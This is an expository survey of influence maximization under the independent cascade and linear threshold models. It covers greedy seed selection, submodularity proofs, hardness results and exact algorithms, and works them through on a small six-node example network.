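# Influence maximization and cascade blocking under the independent cascade and linear threshold models

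## The two models of how a cascade spreads

Influence maximization is the problem of choosing a few starting nodes in a network so that something passing from node to node reaches as many nodes as possible. In cascade blocking, a defender with limited resources tries to contain a spread that someone else has started or may start. What spreads may be a product, a rumour, a fault in a power grid, or a malicious instruction passed from one program to the next. Neither problem has a definite answer without a model of how the spread works. Most of the research uses one of two probabilistic models, independent cascade or linear threshold.

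Both models run on a directed network, a set of nodes with one-way edges between them. An edge u→v means that u can affect v, and two nodes that can affect each other have an edge in each direction. The nodes with an edge into v are its in-neighbours. At any moment a node is either active, meaning that the cascade has reached it, or inactive. The cascade starts from a seed set S of initially active nodes, usually limited to k nodes. Because chance affects how far the cascade goes, the spread σ(S) is defined as the expected number of active nodes at the end, including the seeds. Influence maximization is the problem of finding the set of at most k nodes with the largest σ(S).

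### From customers to seed sets

The problem came out of marketing. In 2001 Domingos and Richardson, in *Mining the Network Value of Customers*, observed that direct marketing valued each customer only by the profit expected from sales to that customer. They added a "network value", the profit expected from other people whom the customer influences, directly or through a chain of others. It can then be worth marketing to a customer who costs more to reach than she will ever spend, while it may not be worth marketing to a profitable customer whose friends would have persuaded her anyway. Domingos and Richardson used a database of 2.8 million film ratings by 72,916 users to fit a statistical model in which each person's probability of buying depends on their neighbours' purchases. One customer's network value depends on which other customers the firm is already marketing to, so finding the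 best set would in general have meant trying every combination, and they used heuristic searches instead. A year later Richardson and Domingos, in *Mining Knowledge-Sharing Sites for Viral Marketing*, greatly reduced the computation required.

*Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003) recast the question as a discrete optimization problem: find the set of k nodes in a network with the largest σ. It also replaced the statistical description of who buys with explicit rules for how activation passes along edges, one step at a time. The threshold rule came from sociology, where *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) described people who act once a certain number or proportion of others have acted. The cascade rule came from the probability theory of interacting particles, and *Talk of the Network* (Goldenberg, Libai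 and Muller, 2001) had already applied it to word of mouth.

### Independent cascade

In the independent cascade model (IC), every edge u→v carries a probability pᵤᵥ. At step 0 only the seeds are active. When a node u first becomes active, at step t, it gets one chance to activate each neighbour v that is still inactive. The attempt succeeds with probability pᵤᵥ, independently of everything that has happened so far, and v then becomes active at step t + 1. Active nodes stay active, and the process stops at the first step that activates no new nodes. Zhang (2026) points out in *Budget-Independent Influence Maximization in Nearly Linear Time* that this takes at most n steps in a network of n nodes, because every earlier step must activate at least one node.

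Suppose that the in-neighbours in some set S have all become active and tried v. The node v stays inactive only if every one of them failed, so the probability that v is active is

gᵥ(S) = 1 − ∏ (1 − pᵤᵥ), with the product taken over all u in S.

A network of six nodes, *a* to *f*, is small enough to work through by hand and will serve as the running example. It has six edges: *a*→*b*, *a*→*c*, *b*→*d*, *c*→*d*, *d*→*e* and *f*→*e*. Each has probability 1/2. Let *a* be the only seed. Then *b* and *c* each become active with probability 1/2. There are two routes to *d*, one through *b* and one through *c*. Each route works with probability 1/4, and they share no edge, so both fail with probability (3/4)² = 9/16 and *d* becomes active with probability 7/16. Node *e* needs *d* to be active and one more success, which gives 7/32. Nothing leads to *f*. Adding up,

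σ({*a*}) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 7/16 + 7/32 = 2.65625.

### Linear threshold

The linear threshold model (LT) puts the randomness in the nodes. Each edge u→v has a weight wᵤᵥ, and the weights of the edges into any one node add up to at most 1. Before the process starts, draw a threshold θᵥ for every node v, uniformly at random between 0 and 1. From then on nothing is random. At each step, an inactive node v becomes active if the total weight of its active in-neighbours has reached its threshold:

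Σ wᵤᵥ ≥ θᵥ, with the sum taken over the active in-neighbours u of v.

Kempe and colleagues draw each threshold at random because nobody knows how much persuading each person needs, and they average over all the possibilities. A uniform draw between 0 and 1 is at most x with probability x, so a set S of active in-neighbours is enough to activate v with probability gᵥ(S) = Σ wᵤᵥ. The problem is much harder when the thresholds are fixed at known values, such as "two active neighbours".

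Suppose every edge of the running example has weight 1/2 and the cascade starts again from *a*. Nodes *b* and *c* behave as before. If only one of them is active, the active weight into *d* is 1/2, so *d* becomes active with probability 1/2. If both are active, the weight is 1, which no threshold can exceed, so *d* always becomes active.

| Node | Probability of ending active, IC | Probability of ending active, LT |
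|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 1 |
| *b* | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| *c* | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| *d* | 7/16 | 1/2 |
| *e* | 7/32 | 1/4 |
| *f* | 0 | 0 |
| σ({*a*}) | 2.65625 | 2.75 |

The whole gap of 0.09375 arises because two routes lead to *d*. With only one route, the two models would agree exactly. They differ when *b* and *c* are both active, which happens with probability 1/4. In that case, two independent attempts activate *d* with probability 3/4 under the independent cascade model, while two weights of 1/2 activate it for certain under the linear threshold model. The two entries for *d* therefore differ by 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, and half of that difference passes on to *e*.

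### One family that contains both

In the general threshold model, gᵥ can be any function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each set of v's in-neighbours. The empty set must get 0, and adding a neighbour must never lower the value. The thresholds are random as before, and v becomes active once gᵥ(active in-neighbours) ≥ θᵥ. LT is the case in which gᵥ is a sum of edge weights.

The general cascade model similarly generalizes IC. The probability pᵥ(u, S) that u activates v may depend on S, the set of v's neighbours that have already tried and failed. The only restriction is that the order of the attempts must not affect the overall probability that v becomes active.

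These two general models are the same model in different notation. To pass from thresholds to cascades, suppose that the nodes in S are active and v is not. Then θᵥ must lie above gᵥ(S), and it is equally likely to be anywhere between there and 1. If u now becomes active, the value rises to gᵥ(S ∪ {u}), and the chance that this rise carries it past the threshold is

pᵥ(u, S) = [gᵥ(S ∪ {u}) − gᵥ(S)] / [1 − gᵥ(S)].

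The conversion in the other direction multiplies the failure probabilities of successive attempts and subtracts the product from 1. *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2015), the longer journal version of the 2003 paper, proves that at every step, each possible set of active nodes has the same probability as before the conversion. It also proves that a node may wait any finite time between meeting its condition and becoming active without changing the distribution of the final active set.

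IC and LT are different members of this family, and neither contains the other, as the example of node *d* shows. Under LT, if *b* has failed to activate *d*, the formula gives *c* a success probability of (1 − 1/2)/(1 − 1/2) = 1. The threshold must be above 1/2 for *b* to have failed, but adding the weight of *c* brings the total to 1, which is enough to meet any threshold. Under IC, *c* still has a 1/2 chance after *b* fails. IC can also be written as a threshold model, with the values 1/2 for *b* alone, 1/2 for *c* alone and 3/4 for both together. LT cannot produce these values, because it adds the two weights and would give 1 for both together.

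It also follows that IC never spreads further than LT when the probabilities in IC equal the weights in LT. The quantity 1 − ∏(1 − pᵤᵥ) is at most Σ pᵤᵥ, so with the same thresholds in both models, every node that IC activates, LT activates too. The size of the difference depends on how often a node has several active neighbours. Kempe and colleagues ran both models on a co-authorship network of 10,748 physicists, choosing the probabilities and weights so that the expected number of neighbours able to activate any given node was 1 in each model. The spread was about 25% lower under IC. The curves otherwise looked almost the same, including in which individual nodes did better or worse than their number of contacts would suggest.

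### Drawing the live edges in advance

Both models can also be described using a random graph drawn before the process starts, and most of the later theory and nearly all the fast algorithms rely on this description. In IC, each edge u→v matters at most once, when u has just become active and v is still inactive, so it makes no difference whether the coin for that edge is flipped then or before the process starts. If all the coins are flipped first, each edge u→v is kept with probability pᵤᵥ, independently of the rest, and the others are deleted. The kept edges are called "live", and they form a live-edge graph. A node ends up active exactly when a path of live edges leads to it from some seed, and the number of edges on the shortest such path is the step at which it becomes active.

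The spread σ(S) is therefore the expected number of nodes reachable from S in a random live-edge graph. The running example has six edges and hence 64 equally likely live-edge graphs. The number of nodes reachable from *a*, including *a* itself, sums to 170 over these graphs, so σ({*a*}) = 170/64 = 2.65625. The original definition does not specify the order in which several newly active nodes try to activate the same neighbour. The live-edge view shows that this order does not affect the outcome once the coin flips are fixed.

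Under LT, each node v instead keeps at most one of its incoming edges. It keeps the edge from u with probability wᵤᵥ and no edge with the remaining probability. In the running example, *b* and *c* each keep or lose their only incoming edge, *d* keeps the edge from either *b* or *c*, and *e* keeps the edge from either *d* or *f*. This gives 16 equally likely graphs, across which *a* reaches a total of 44 nodes, an average of 44/16 = 2.75 per graph.

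It is less obvious why this reproduces the threshold process, and Kempe and colleagues prove it by comparing the two processes step by step. Suppose that v is still inactive although in-neighbours of total weight W are active, and that further in-neighbours of total weight w have just become active. In the threshold process, θᵥ must be above W, and the chance that it is at most W + w is w/(1 − W). In the live-edge process, v has no live edge from the earlier neighbours, which has probability 1 − W. Given that, the chance that it has a live edge from one of the new neighbours is also w/(1 − W). An inactive node therefore has the same chance of activating at each step in both processes, so they have the same distribution over final active sets. For example, take seeds *a* and *f*. If *f* has not activated *e*, then θₑ is above 1/2, and *e* will activate if *d* ever does. In the live-edge process,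 the live edge into *e* comes from either *d* or *f*, so if it does not come from *f*, it comes from *d*.

The match holds for the distribution, but not for each individual draw. If the threshold θ at *d* is 0.7, node *d* needs both *b* and *c* to activate, whereas in a live-edge graph one live path is always enough. The difference disappears only after averaging over all thresholds.

Kempe and colleagues call the general form of this construction the triggering model. Each node v has a random "triggering set" of in-neighbours, independent of the sets at other nodes, and v becomes active as soon as any member of that set is active. IC includes each in-neighbour independently, and LT includes at most one. A third version, "Only-Listen-Once", includes either all of them or none. If each node of the running example has an even chance of all or none, *d* becomes active with probability 3/8 and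 σ({*a*}) is 2.5625. Every edge is live with probability 1/2 in all three versions, but they differ in how the edges into the same node are correlated. The spread is lower when these edges tend to be live together, because the extra live edges are often redundant, and higher when they exclude each other.

Every triggering model is a general threshold model, but some general threshold models have no live-edge form. Kempe and colleagues give the example of a node v with four in-neighbours, where the first two to try each succeed with probability 1/2 and any later attempt fails. If v had a distribution over triggering sets, the empty set would have probability 1/4, because v stays inactive a quarter of the time when all four neighbours are active. With only two active, v also stays inactive a quarter of the time, and the empty set already accounts for all of that, so sets of one or two neighbours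 would have probability 0. With one active, v stays inactive half the time, so each set of three would have probability 1/4. The four sets of three and the empty set would then total 5/4, so the set of all four would need a probability of −1/4.

*Higher order monotonicity and submodularity of influence in social networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) restates a theorem by Salek and colleagues that a live-edge form exists exactly when the successive differences of gᵥ alternate in sign at every order. The first two orders require that an extra active neighbour never lowers gᵥ and that it has diminishing returns. *The Local-to-Global AD-k Conjecture is Resolved* (Chen, 2026) shows that the live-edge calculation still gives correct answers for models that fail this condition, if one accepts negative weights and does the sums as usual.

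### What the models take for granted

Activation is permanent in both models. This assumption fits purchases better than beliefs, which people can abandon, or computer infections, which someone can remove. Kempe and colleagues show how to relax it for a process that runs for a fixed number of steps, with new thresholds at each step. They copy every node once per step and add edges from each copy to the neighbours' copies at the next step. The quantity to maximize becomes the total time that nodes spend active.

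In IC each edge gets a single attempt, but epidemic models usually work differently. In the susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model, an infected node can keep making contacts until it recovers (Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan, *Opinion Dynamics*, 2025). SIR also has a live-edge graph (*A Thorough Comparison Between Independent Cascade and Susceptible-Infected-Recovered Models*, 2024), but a node that stays infected for a long time has more chances on all its outgoing edges, so those edges tend to be live together.

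That conflicts with another assumption of IC, that edges transmit independently. This assumption can also fail for reasons unrelated to infection time. If one version of a rumour is more convincing than another, its successes will be correlated across the whole network, and a model that treats edges as independent will predict too many medium-sized cascades and too few very small or very large ones.

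Finally, whoever chooses the seeds is assumed to know the network and every probability or weight in it. Kempe and colleagues set these values by hand rather than estimating them from data, and their results depended heavily on the values they chose. In the physicists' network, with a probability of 1% on every edge, each seed activated about three other nodes on average. At 10%, a single well-chosen seed activated almost a quarter of the network.

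## Why greedy seed selection works, and how close to optimal it gets

There are about 10¹³⁷ ways to choose 50 seeds from the 10,748 physicists in the co-authorship network that Kempe and colleagues studied, so no computer can compare them all. The greedy algorithm builds the seed set one node at a time. At each step it adds the node v with the largest marginal gain σ(S ∪ {v}) − σ(S), where S is the set chosen so far, and it never removes a node. Choosing 50 seeds this way takes roughly half a million evaluations of σ. Because spread is submodular under both IC and LT, the greedy set always attains at least 63% of the largest possible spread. For many other optimization problems, greedy selection can end up arbitrarily far from the best answer.

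### Diminishing returns

A function of sets is submodular if adding an element to a set raises its value at least as much as adding the same element to any larger set that contains the first. For spread, this means that

σ(S ∪ {v}) − σ(S) ≥ σ(T ∪ {v}) − σ(T) whenever S ⊆ T.

The proof by Kempe and colleagues starts with a single live-edge graph. Let R(v) be the set of nodes reachable from v in that graph, including v. A seed set S activates the union of the sets R(u) for all u in S. Adding v contributes the nodes of R(v) that are not in this union. If T contains S, the union for T contains the union for S, so v contributes at most as many new nodes to T as to S. The inequality therefore holds in every live-edge graph, and it also holds for σ because σ is an average over these graphs, weighted by their probabilities.

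The argument relies only on IC and LT having a live-edge form, so it covers every triggering model. It also works when nodes have different weights, as long as none are negative.

In the running example under IC, node *d* alone has a spread of 1.5, because it activates *e* half the time. If *a* is already a seed, *d* adds something only when the cascade from *a* fails to reach it, which has probability 9/16. That cascade can reach *e* only through *d*, so *e* is also inactive in those cases and *d* still adds 1.5 on average. Its gain is therefore 9/16 × 1.5 = 0.84375. The remaining 0.65625 of its spread is the expected number of nodes that *a* and *d* can both reach.

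| Node | Gain as the first seed | Gain once *a* is a seed | Gain once *a* and *f* are seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 2.65625 | – | – |
| *b* or *c* | 1.75 | 0.78125 | 0.734375 |
| *d* | 1.5 | 0.84375 | 0.703125 |
| *e* | 1 | 0.78125 | 0.390625 |
| *f* | 1.5 | 1.390625 | – |

Greedy picks *a* and then *f*, for a spread of 4.046875, the largest possible for two seeds here. Picking the two nodes with the largest individual spreads would give *a* and *b* (or *c*), with a spread of 3.4375. Node *f* has a smaller individual spread than *b*, but the nodes it reaches hardly overlap with those *a* reaches.

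### The greedy guarantee

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that greedy has the same guarantee for every submodular function that is non-negative and monotone, meaning that adding an element never lowers its value. Let S* be the best set of k seeds and Sᵢ the first i seeds that greedy picks. Suppose someone now added all of S* to Sᵢ. The resulting spread would be at least σ(S*), because extra seeds never reduce spread. Now add the k nodes of S* one by one. By submodularity, each of them raises the spread by at most its marginal gain on Sᵢ, and none of those gains is larger than the one greedy takes at its next step. Hence

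σ(S*) − σ(Sᵢ) ≤ k · [σ(Sᵢ₊₁) − σ(Sᵢ)].

The left-hand side is the gap that still separates greedy from the optimum, so each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. The gap starts at σ(S*), when greedy has no seeds, and shrinks at every step to at most 1 − 1/k of its previous size. After k steps,

σ(Sₖ) ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ] · σ(S*).

The guarantee is 100% with one seed, 75% with two, about 70% with three, and about 65% with ten. As the number of seeds k grows, it falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63.2%, but never goes below it.

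These are worst-case figures, and the same reasoning often gives a better guarantee for a particular network. In the running example, greedy first picks *a*, which has a spread of 2.65625. Adding the two largest remaining gains gives 4.890625, an upper bound on the spread of any pair. Greedy's pair has a spread of 4.046875, over 82% of that bound, so it must achieve more than the guaranteed 75% of the best pair's spread, and showing this doesn't require checking any other pair.

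The proof assumes that greedy knows σ exactly, but in practice greedy has to estimate it, usually by simulating the cascade many times from the same seeds and averaging the number of active nodes. Kempe and colleagues show that on the order of (n²/ε²) ln(1/δ) simulations bring the estimate within a fraction ε of σ with probability at least 1 − δ. If every estimate is that accurate, the node that greedy picks is at most 2ε·σ(S*) worse than the best one available, and over k steps these errors lower the guaranteed spread by less than 2kε of the optimum. With ten seeds and an error of 0.1%, the guarantee drops by less than two percentage points, so papers usually state it as 1 − 1/e minus a small term. For a network of 10,000 nodes and a 1% error, the worst-case bound is above a trillion simulations, and much of the later research has gone into reaching the same guarantee with far less computation.

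Simulation can fail to estimate weighted spread when node weights are very unequal. Suppose a node worth a million others becomes active in one cascade out of a million. It adds as much to the expected weighted spread as an ordinary seed does, but a few thousand simulations will almost certainly miss it. Kempe and colleagues left open how well one can estimate spread when the weights are arbitrary.

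### Beyond live-edge graphs

Some models, such as the decreasing cascade model, have diminishing returns at each node but no live-edge form. In the decreasing cascade model, the success probability pᵥ(u, S) never rises as the set S of neighbours that have already failed grows. This model includes the earlier example of a node that ignores every attempt after the first two, so the proof by reachable sets does not cover the whole model.

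Kempe and colleagues proved diminishing returns separately for the decreasing cascade model. To measure what a new seed x adds to a seed set A, they let the cascade from A finish and then activate x. The delay does not change the distribution of the final active set. If the cascade from A activated the nodes in B, x starts a new cascade among the remaining nodes, with success probabilities that account for the failed attempts by nodes in B. Adding nodes to A leaves fewer nodes for x to activate and does not raise the success probabilities, so x adds no more than it did before.

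LT does not satisfy the condition for this proof, because a neighbour's chance of success can rise after others have failed, as *c*'s does once *b* has failed to activate *d*. In 2003 Kempe and colleagues conjectured that one weaker condition was enough for all these models. They proposed that σ is submodular in the general threshold model whenever every local function gᵥ is monotone and submodular. Mossel and Roch proved this in *Submodularity of Influence in Social Networks* (2009).

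They work with an equivalent form of submodularity:

σ(A) + σ(B) ≥ σ(A ∩ B) + σ(A ∪ B).

The idea is to run four cascades side by side, starting from A, B, their intersection and their union. The thresholds are linked so that every node active in the intersection's cascade is also active in the cascades from both A and B, and every node active in the union's cascade is also active in at least one of those two. Counting active nodes then gives the inequality.

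Using the same thresholds in all four cascades achieves only half of this. Take node *d* under LT, with A = {*b*}, B = {*c*} and a threshold of 0.7. The union activates *d*, but neither *b* nor *c* does alone. Mossel and Roch avoid this problem by adding the seeds in stages: first those in both sets, then those only in A, and finally those only in B. If v is still inactive when the last stage begins, its threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between the current value of gᵥ and 1, so replacing the threshold's distance above gᵥ with its distance below 1 changes no probabilities. With this replacement in the cascades from B and from the union, v becomes active once gᵥ has risen by at least 1 − θᵥ since the start of the last stage.

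The required rise for *d* is now 0.3, and the weight of *c* provides 0.5, so *c* alone activates *d*. In general, the cascade from B enters the last stage with no more active nodes than the cascade from the union. By submodularity, the same new seeds then raise gᵥ at least as much in the cascade from B. The cascade from B therefore activates every node that the cascade from the union activates in the last stage, and the cascade from A contains every node that the cascade from the union activated earlier.

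The result also covers LT when the weights into a node add up to more than 1, as long as the total is capped at 1. The condition on gᵥ is also necessary, since Mossel and Roch show that any function without diminishing returns can be used to build a network whose spread is not submodular. The distribution of the thresholds matters for the same reason. Suppose θ is at most x with probability x², which makes low thresholds rarer than under a uniform draw. One active neighbour of weight 1/2 then activates *d* with probability 1/4, while two activate it for certain. The second neighbour adds three times as much as the first, so the guarantee no longer applies.

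Chen, with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, has extended the theorem from diminishing returns to differences of every higher order. The proof again uses live-edge graphs. In any such graph, adding u to the seeds S lowers the gain from adding v later by the number of nodes that both u and v can reach but S cannot. With ordinary probabilities, the average of this number cannot be negative, so spread is submodular. Some threshold models require negative weights, which could in principle make the average negative. Chen sorts the live-edge graphs into groups, each of which specifies at most two live edges into any node, and local submodularity ensures that no group has a negative total weight.

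A planner may also want to offer many people a discount instead of giving a few people a free product. In *How to Influence People with Partial Incentives*, Demaine, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2014) let the planner divide the budget freely, and any amount spent on a node counts towards its threshold. They build on Mossel and Roch's theorem to show that greedy keeps its guarantee. Dividing the budget can greatly increase the spread. One of their examples is a one-way ring of n nodes with edge weights of 1 − K/n and a budget of K. If the planner spends K/n on each node, every node activates once its predecessor does, so a single activation anywhere spreads to the whole ring. For K = 3 and a large ring, this reaches about 95% of the nodes on average, while three evenly spaced seeds reach about 63%.

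### Why no fast algorithm does better under independent cascade

Kempe and colleagues show that guaranteeing any fraction of the optimum above 1 − 1/e is NP-hard on directed networks under IC. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would yield one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, so such an algorithm exists only if P = NP, which most researchers think is false.

The hardness proof starts from maximum coverage, where the goal is to choose k of m subsets so that together they cover as many of n items as possible. Feige had already proved that this problem is NP-hard to approximate within any ratio better than 1 − 1/e. The reduction to influence maximization creates one node for each subset and n identical nodes for each item, with an edge of probability 1 from each subset to every copy of the items it contains. If k chosen subsets cover r items, seeding their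 nodes activates exactly k + nr nodes. Seeding a copy of an item never helps, since seeding a subset that contains the item would activate that copy and more. The copies make the k seeds a negligible part of the total, so an algorithm that beat 1 − 1/e for influence maximization would also beat it for maximum coverage.

Every edge in this construction has probability 1, so computing the spread of a seed set is trivial. Liu and Tao (2026) point out in *Algorithms and Complexity of Influence Maximization on Directed Acyclic Graphs* that the hardness must come entirely from choosing the seeds. They also note that the network has no cycles, so a strict hierarchy does not make the problem easier to approximate. Demaine and colleagues prove the same limit for deterministic triggering models with constant-size triggering sets.

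Coverage also shows how badly greedy can do. Suppose we want to cover eight items with two of the subsets {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {1, 2, 5, 6}. The first two are the optimal choice and cover everything. But all three subsets have four items, so greedy may start with {1, 2, 5, 6}. Either of the others then adds only two items, for a total of six out of eight, which is exactly the 75% that the theorem guarantees for k = 2. Similar examples exist for every k, as Schoenebeck, Tao and Yu (2020) explain in *Limitations of Greed*, so a better analysis of greedy could not improve its guarantee on directed networks.

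These results depend on submodularity. Without it, for example with fixed thresholds, guaranteeing even a 1/n^(1−ε) fraction of the optimum is NP-hard for every ε > 0.

### Hardness under linear threshold

The coverage construction does not work under LT. The weights into an item must add up to at most 1, so if several subsets contain the item, seeding just one of them is not guaranteed to activate it.

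Demaine and colleagues show that if a network has no cycles and the seeds must be sources (nodes with no incoming edges), greedy finds the optimal seed set under LT. In the live-edge view, each node keeps at most one incoming edge, so following live edges backwards from any node gives a single path, which reaches at most one source. Different sources therefore never reach the same node in the same live-edge graph, and their spreads add up. In the running example under LT, σ({*a*}) = 2.75 and σ({*f*}) = 1.5, and the two together have a spread of 4.25.

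In general, though, finding the best seed set is NP-hard under LT too. Kempe and colleagues prove this from the vertex cover problem, which is to decide whether some k nodes of an undirected network include at least one end of every edge. They replace each undirected edge with two directed ones and give every edge into v a weight of one divided by the number of v's neighbours. If the seeds form a vertex cover, every other node has only seeds as neighbours, so the weight on it is 1 and it always becomes active, giving σ = n. If the seeds leave some edge uncovered, there is a positive probability that both its ends draw thresholds so close to 1 that neither can activate before the other, so σ < n. An algorithm that found the best k seeds would therefore also solve vertex cover.

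This shows that the exact optimum is hard to find, but we can infer little from it about how hard it is to get close. For example, if each end of an uncovered edge has ten neighbours, and all of them except the other end are active, both ends will activate unless both thresholds are above 0.9, which has a probability of 1%.

Liu and Tao strengthen the result by proving that, for some constant τ > 0, it is NP-hard to get within a factor 1 − τ of the optimum under LT, even on networks without cycles. They also start from vertex cover, but they replace each edge between u and v with four copies of a gadget, so that leaving an edge uncovered substantially reduces the spread. Each copy has two new nodes, xᵤ and xᵥ, and the edges u→xᵤ with weight 0.8, v→xᵥ with weight 0.4, and xᵤ→xᵥ with weight 0.4. Each new node also has many followers that always activate when it does, so it counts for w nodes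 in total. The budget is k seeds for a cover plus one seed for each copy of the gadget.

If u is a seed, the planner seeds xᵥ, and xᵤ becomes active with probability 0.8. If v is a seed, the planner seeds xᵤ, and xᵥ becomes active with probability 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Either way, each copy contributes 1.8w. If neither u nor v is a seed, the best single seed is xᵤ, and the copy contributes only 1.4w. Most of the proof is checking that no other way of using the budget, such as seeding both xᵤ and xᵥ in some copies, makes up for the loss.

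The resulting constant τ is very small, so for LT on directed networks the hardness results exclude only guarantees very close to 100% of the optimum, while greedy guarantees about 63%. Under IC, the hardness results exclude any guarantee better than greedy's.

### Computing spread exactly

Evaluating σ for a single seed set is hard in a different way, because it involves counting the live-edge graphs that contain a path from the seeds to a particular node. The class #P consists of the counting versions of NP problems, in which the task is to find how many solutions exist rather than whether one does. A problem is #P-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in #P. Such an algorithm would be at least as surprising as P = NP, since counting solutions also shows whether there are any.

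Chen, Wang and Wang (2010) proved in *Scalable Influence Maximization for Prevalent Viral Marketing in Large-Scale Social Networks* that computing σ under IC is #P-hard. They reduce from the problem of counting the subgraphs of a directed network that contain a path from s to t, which was already known to be #P-hard. They set every edge probability to 1/2, so that all subgraphs are equally likely to be the live-edge graph, and compute σ({s}). They then add a new node t′ with an edge t→t′ of probability 1 and compute σ({s}) again. Because t′ is active exactly when t is, the increase in σ({s}) is the probability that s reaches t. Multiplying this probability by the total number of subgraphs gives the count.

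In the running example, attaching a new node to *d* in this way raises σ({*a*}) from 2.65625 to 3.09375. The difference is 7/16, so *a* reaches *d* in 28 of the 64 subgraphs.

Computing σ is also #P-hard under LT, but it is easy on networks without cycles. The nodes can be processed in an order in which every edge points forward, with each node's activation probability computed as the weighted sum of its in-neighbours' probabilities. Under IC, the problem stays #P-hard even on these networks, as Liu and Tao note. A node's in-neighbours may have been activated by the same earlier nodes, so their separate probabilities are not enough to compute the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

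Simulation can still estimate σ well, because every cascade activates at least the seeds and so σ is never tiny compared with the possible cascade sizes. Estimating the probability of reaching one particular node to within a small percentage is much harder when that probability is tiny.

### Undirected networks

Many social ties, such as friendship and co-authorship, go both ways, so the coverage construction fails for them under IC. If all its edges also worked backwards with probability 1, seeding one subset would activate its items, which would activate every other subset containing them, and the cascade would reach everything connected to the seed.

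Khanna and Lucier (2014), in *Influence Maximization in Undirected Networks*, prove that under IC on undirected networks, greedy attains at least 1 − 1/e + c of the optimum, for some constant c > 0 that depends on neither the network nor the budget. Their proof analyses how the random live edges connect an arbitrary finite network. The result still holds when some nodes count for more than others and when only certain nodes may serve as seeds. However, there is some constant fraction of the optimum, below 1, that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee on undirected networks unless P = NP.

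Greedy's guarantee behaves differently under LT on undirected networks in which all the neighbours of a node have equal weight. Schoenebeck and colleagues prove that it exceeds 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ by at least a constant times 1/k³, and they construct networks where the excess is at most a constant times 1/k^0.2. The improvement therefore vanishes as the budget k grows, but the two bounds are far apart and the upper one shrinks slowly, falling by a factor of ten only when k grows 100,000-fold. The improvement could still be noticeable for small budgets. If nodes have different weights, greedy's guarantee does not improve at all.

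The contrast probably arises because an undirected edge can still work almost entirely one way under LT. Suppose u has a thousand neighbours and v's only neighbour is u. Once active, u always activates v, but v activates u with probability only 1/1000. Under IC the edge has the same probability in both directions, so this imbalance cannot arise.

### Networks simple enough for exact answers

On some networks, one can find the best seed set exactly or run greedy without estimation error. Liu and Tao study trees whose edges all point away from a root. Every node then has at most one in-neighbour, so IC and LT coincide, and a node's chance of becoming active depends only on its nearest seed ancestor. Their algorithm works through the tree one subtree at a time and finds the best k seeds in time proportional to n²k².

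The two models differ again when the edges are reversed to point towards the root. Under LT the influence arriving from different branches adds up, and a polynomial-time algorithm finds the optimum. Under IC finding the optimum is NP-hard, but Liu and Tao show how to come within any chosen fraction ε of it in time polynomial in both n and 1/ε. For each subtree and each number of seeds, their algorithm records the achievable combinations of the spread inside the subtree and the probability that its top node becomes active. It tracks both because seeds that do slightly worse inside the subtree may pass more influence upwards. Rounding both quantities to multiples of ε/n² keeps the list short.

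Požar (2026), in *Exact Greedy Influence Maximization in Linear Time on Bounded-Treewidth Graphs*, extends exact computation of σ beyond trees. Treewidth measures how far a network is from being a tree. Trees have treewidth 1, and the running example, with its loop through *a*, *b*, *d* and *c*, has treewidth 2. Networks of low treewidth have many small groups of nodes whose removal would split the network in two. One side of such a split affects the rest of the network only by determining which nodes in the group can reach which others through that side. Požar's algorithm computes the probability of every possible pattern of reachability within the group and combines the patterns piece by piece to get σ.

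Reverse-mode differentiation, the method used to compute gradients when training neural networks, can find the marginal gains of all nodes at once. Suppose an artificial source has an edge to every node v that is live with probability xᵥ, where xᵥ is 1 for seeds and 0 for all other nodes. If only xᵥ varies, for some non-seed v, the spread is (1 − xᵥ)·σ(S) + xᵥ·σ(S ∪ {v}), which is linear in xᵥ with slope equal to the marginal gain of v. A single backward pass computes these slopes for all nodes, with about as much computation as evaluating σ once.

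For a fixed treewidth w and budget k, the running time of exact greedy therefore grows only linearly with the number of nodes. In Požar's experiments on artificial networks, the running time hardly depended on the edge probabilities, and exact greedy was much faster than sampling methods in the settings hardest for them. However, the number of patterns grows roughly as 2 to the power w², so the method is practical only on networks that are close to trees. Even there it speeds up only greedy selection, and finding the true optimum is NP-hard under IC even at treewidth 1.

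## Fixed thresholds and influence that needs reinforcement

Suppose that node *d* in the running example activates only when both *b* and *c* are active, while every other edge still works with probability 1/2. Seeding only *b* or only *c* then gives a spread of 1, because neither can activate *d* alone. Seeding both gives 3.5, because *d* always activates and *e* activates half the time. Adding *c* increases the spread by 1 when there are no other seeds but by 2.5 when *b* is already a seed, so spread is no longer submodular. The same happens under LT if the threshold at *d* is known to be 0.7.

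Greedy still picks the best pair here, *a* and *f*. It does much worse if *d* is replaced with 1,000 copies, each of which needs both *b* and *c*, and *a* cannot be a seed. Alone, *b* and *c* each add 1, while *f* or any copy of *d* adds 1.5, so greedy never picks *b* or *c* and ends with a spread of 2.75. Seeding *b* and *c* would activate 1,003 nodes. The greedy guarantee fails because its proof assumes that the best seeds together add no more than the sum of what each adds alone.

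### Clustered and dispersed seeds

Under IC and LT, seeds placed close together tend to reach the same nodes, so spreading them out usually works better. When nodes need reinforcement, seeds far apart may activate no other nodes, while seeds close together can activate nodes that none of them could activate alone.

*Don't Be Greedy* (Angell and Schoenebeck, 2016) compares IC with a "deflated" version on a random network of 10,000 nodes and 50,000 edges. In the deflated version, a single active neighbour has only a tenth of its usual chance of activating a node, while two or more have their usual combined effect. One seed activated 13.3 nodes on average under IC and 1.3 under the deflated model. With ten seeds, the averages were 101.4 and 96.1. An algorithm that judges seeds one at a time would therefore assign almost no value to seeds in a region where ten together do nearly as well as under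 IC.

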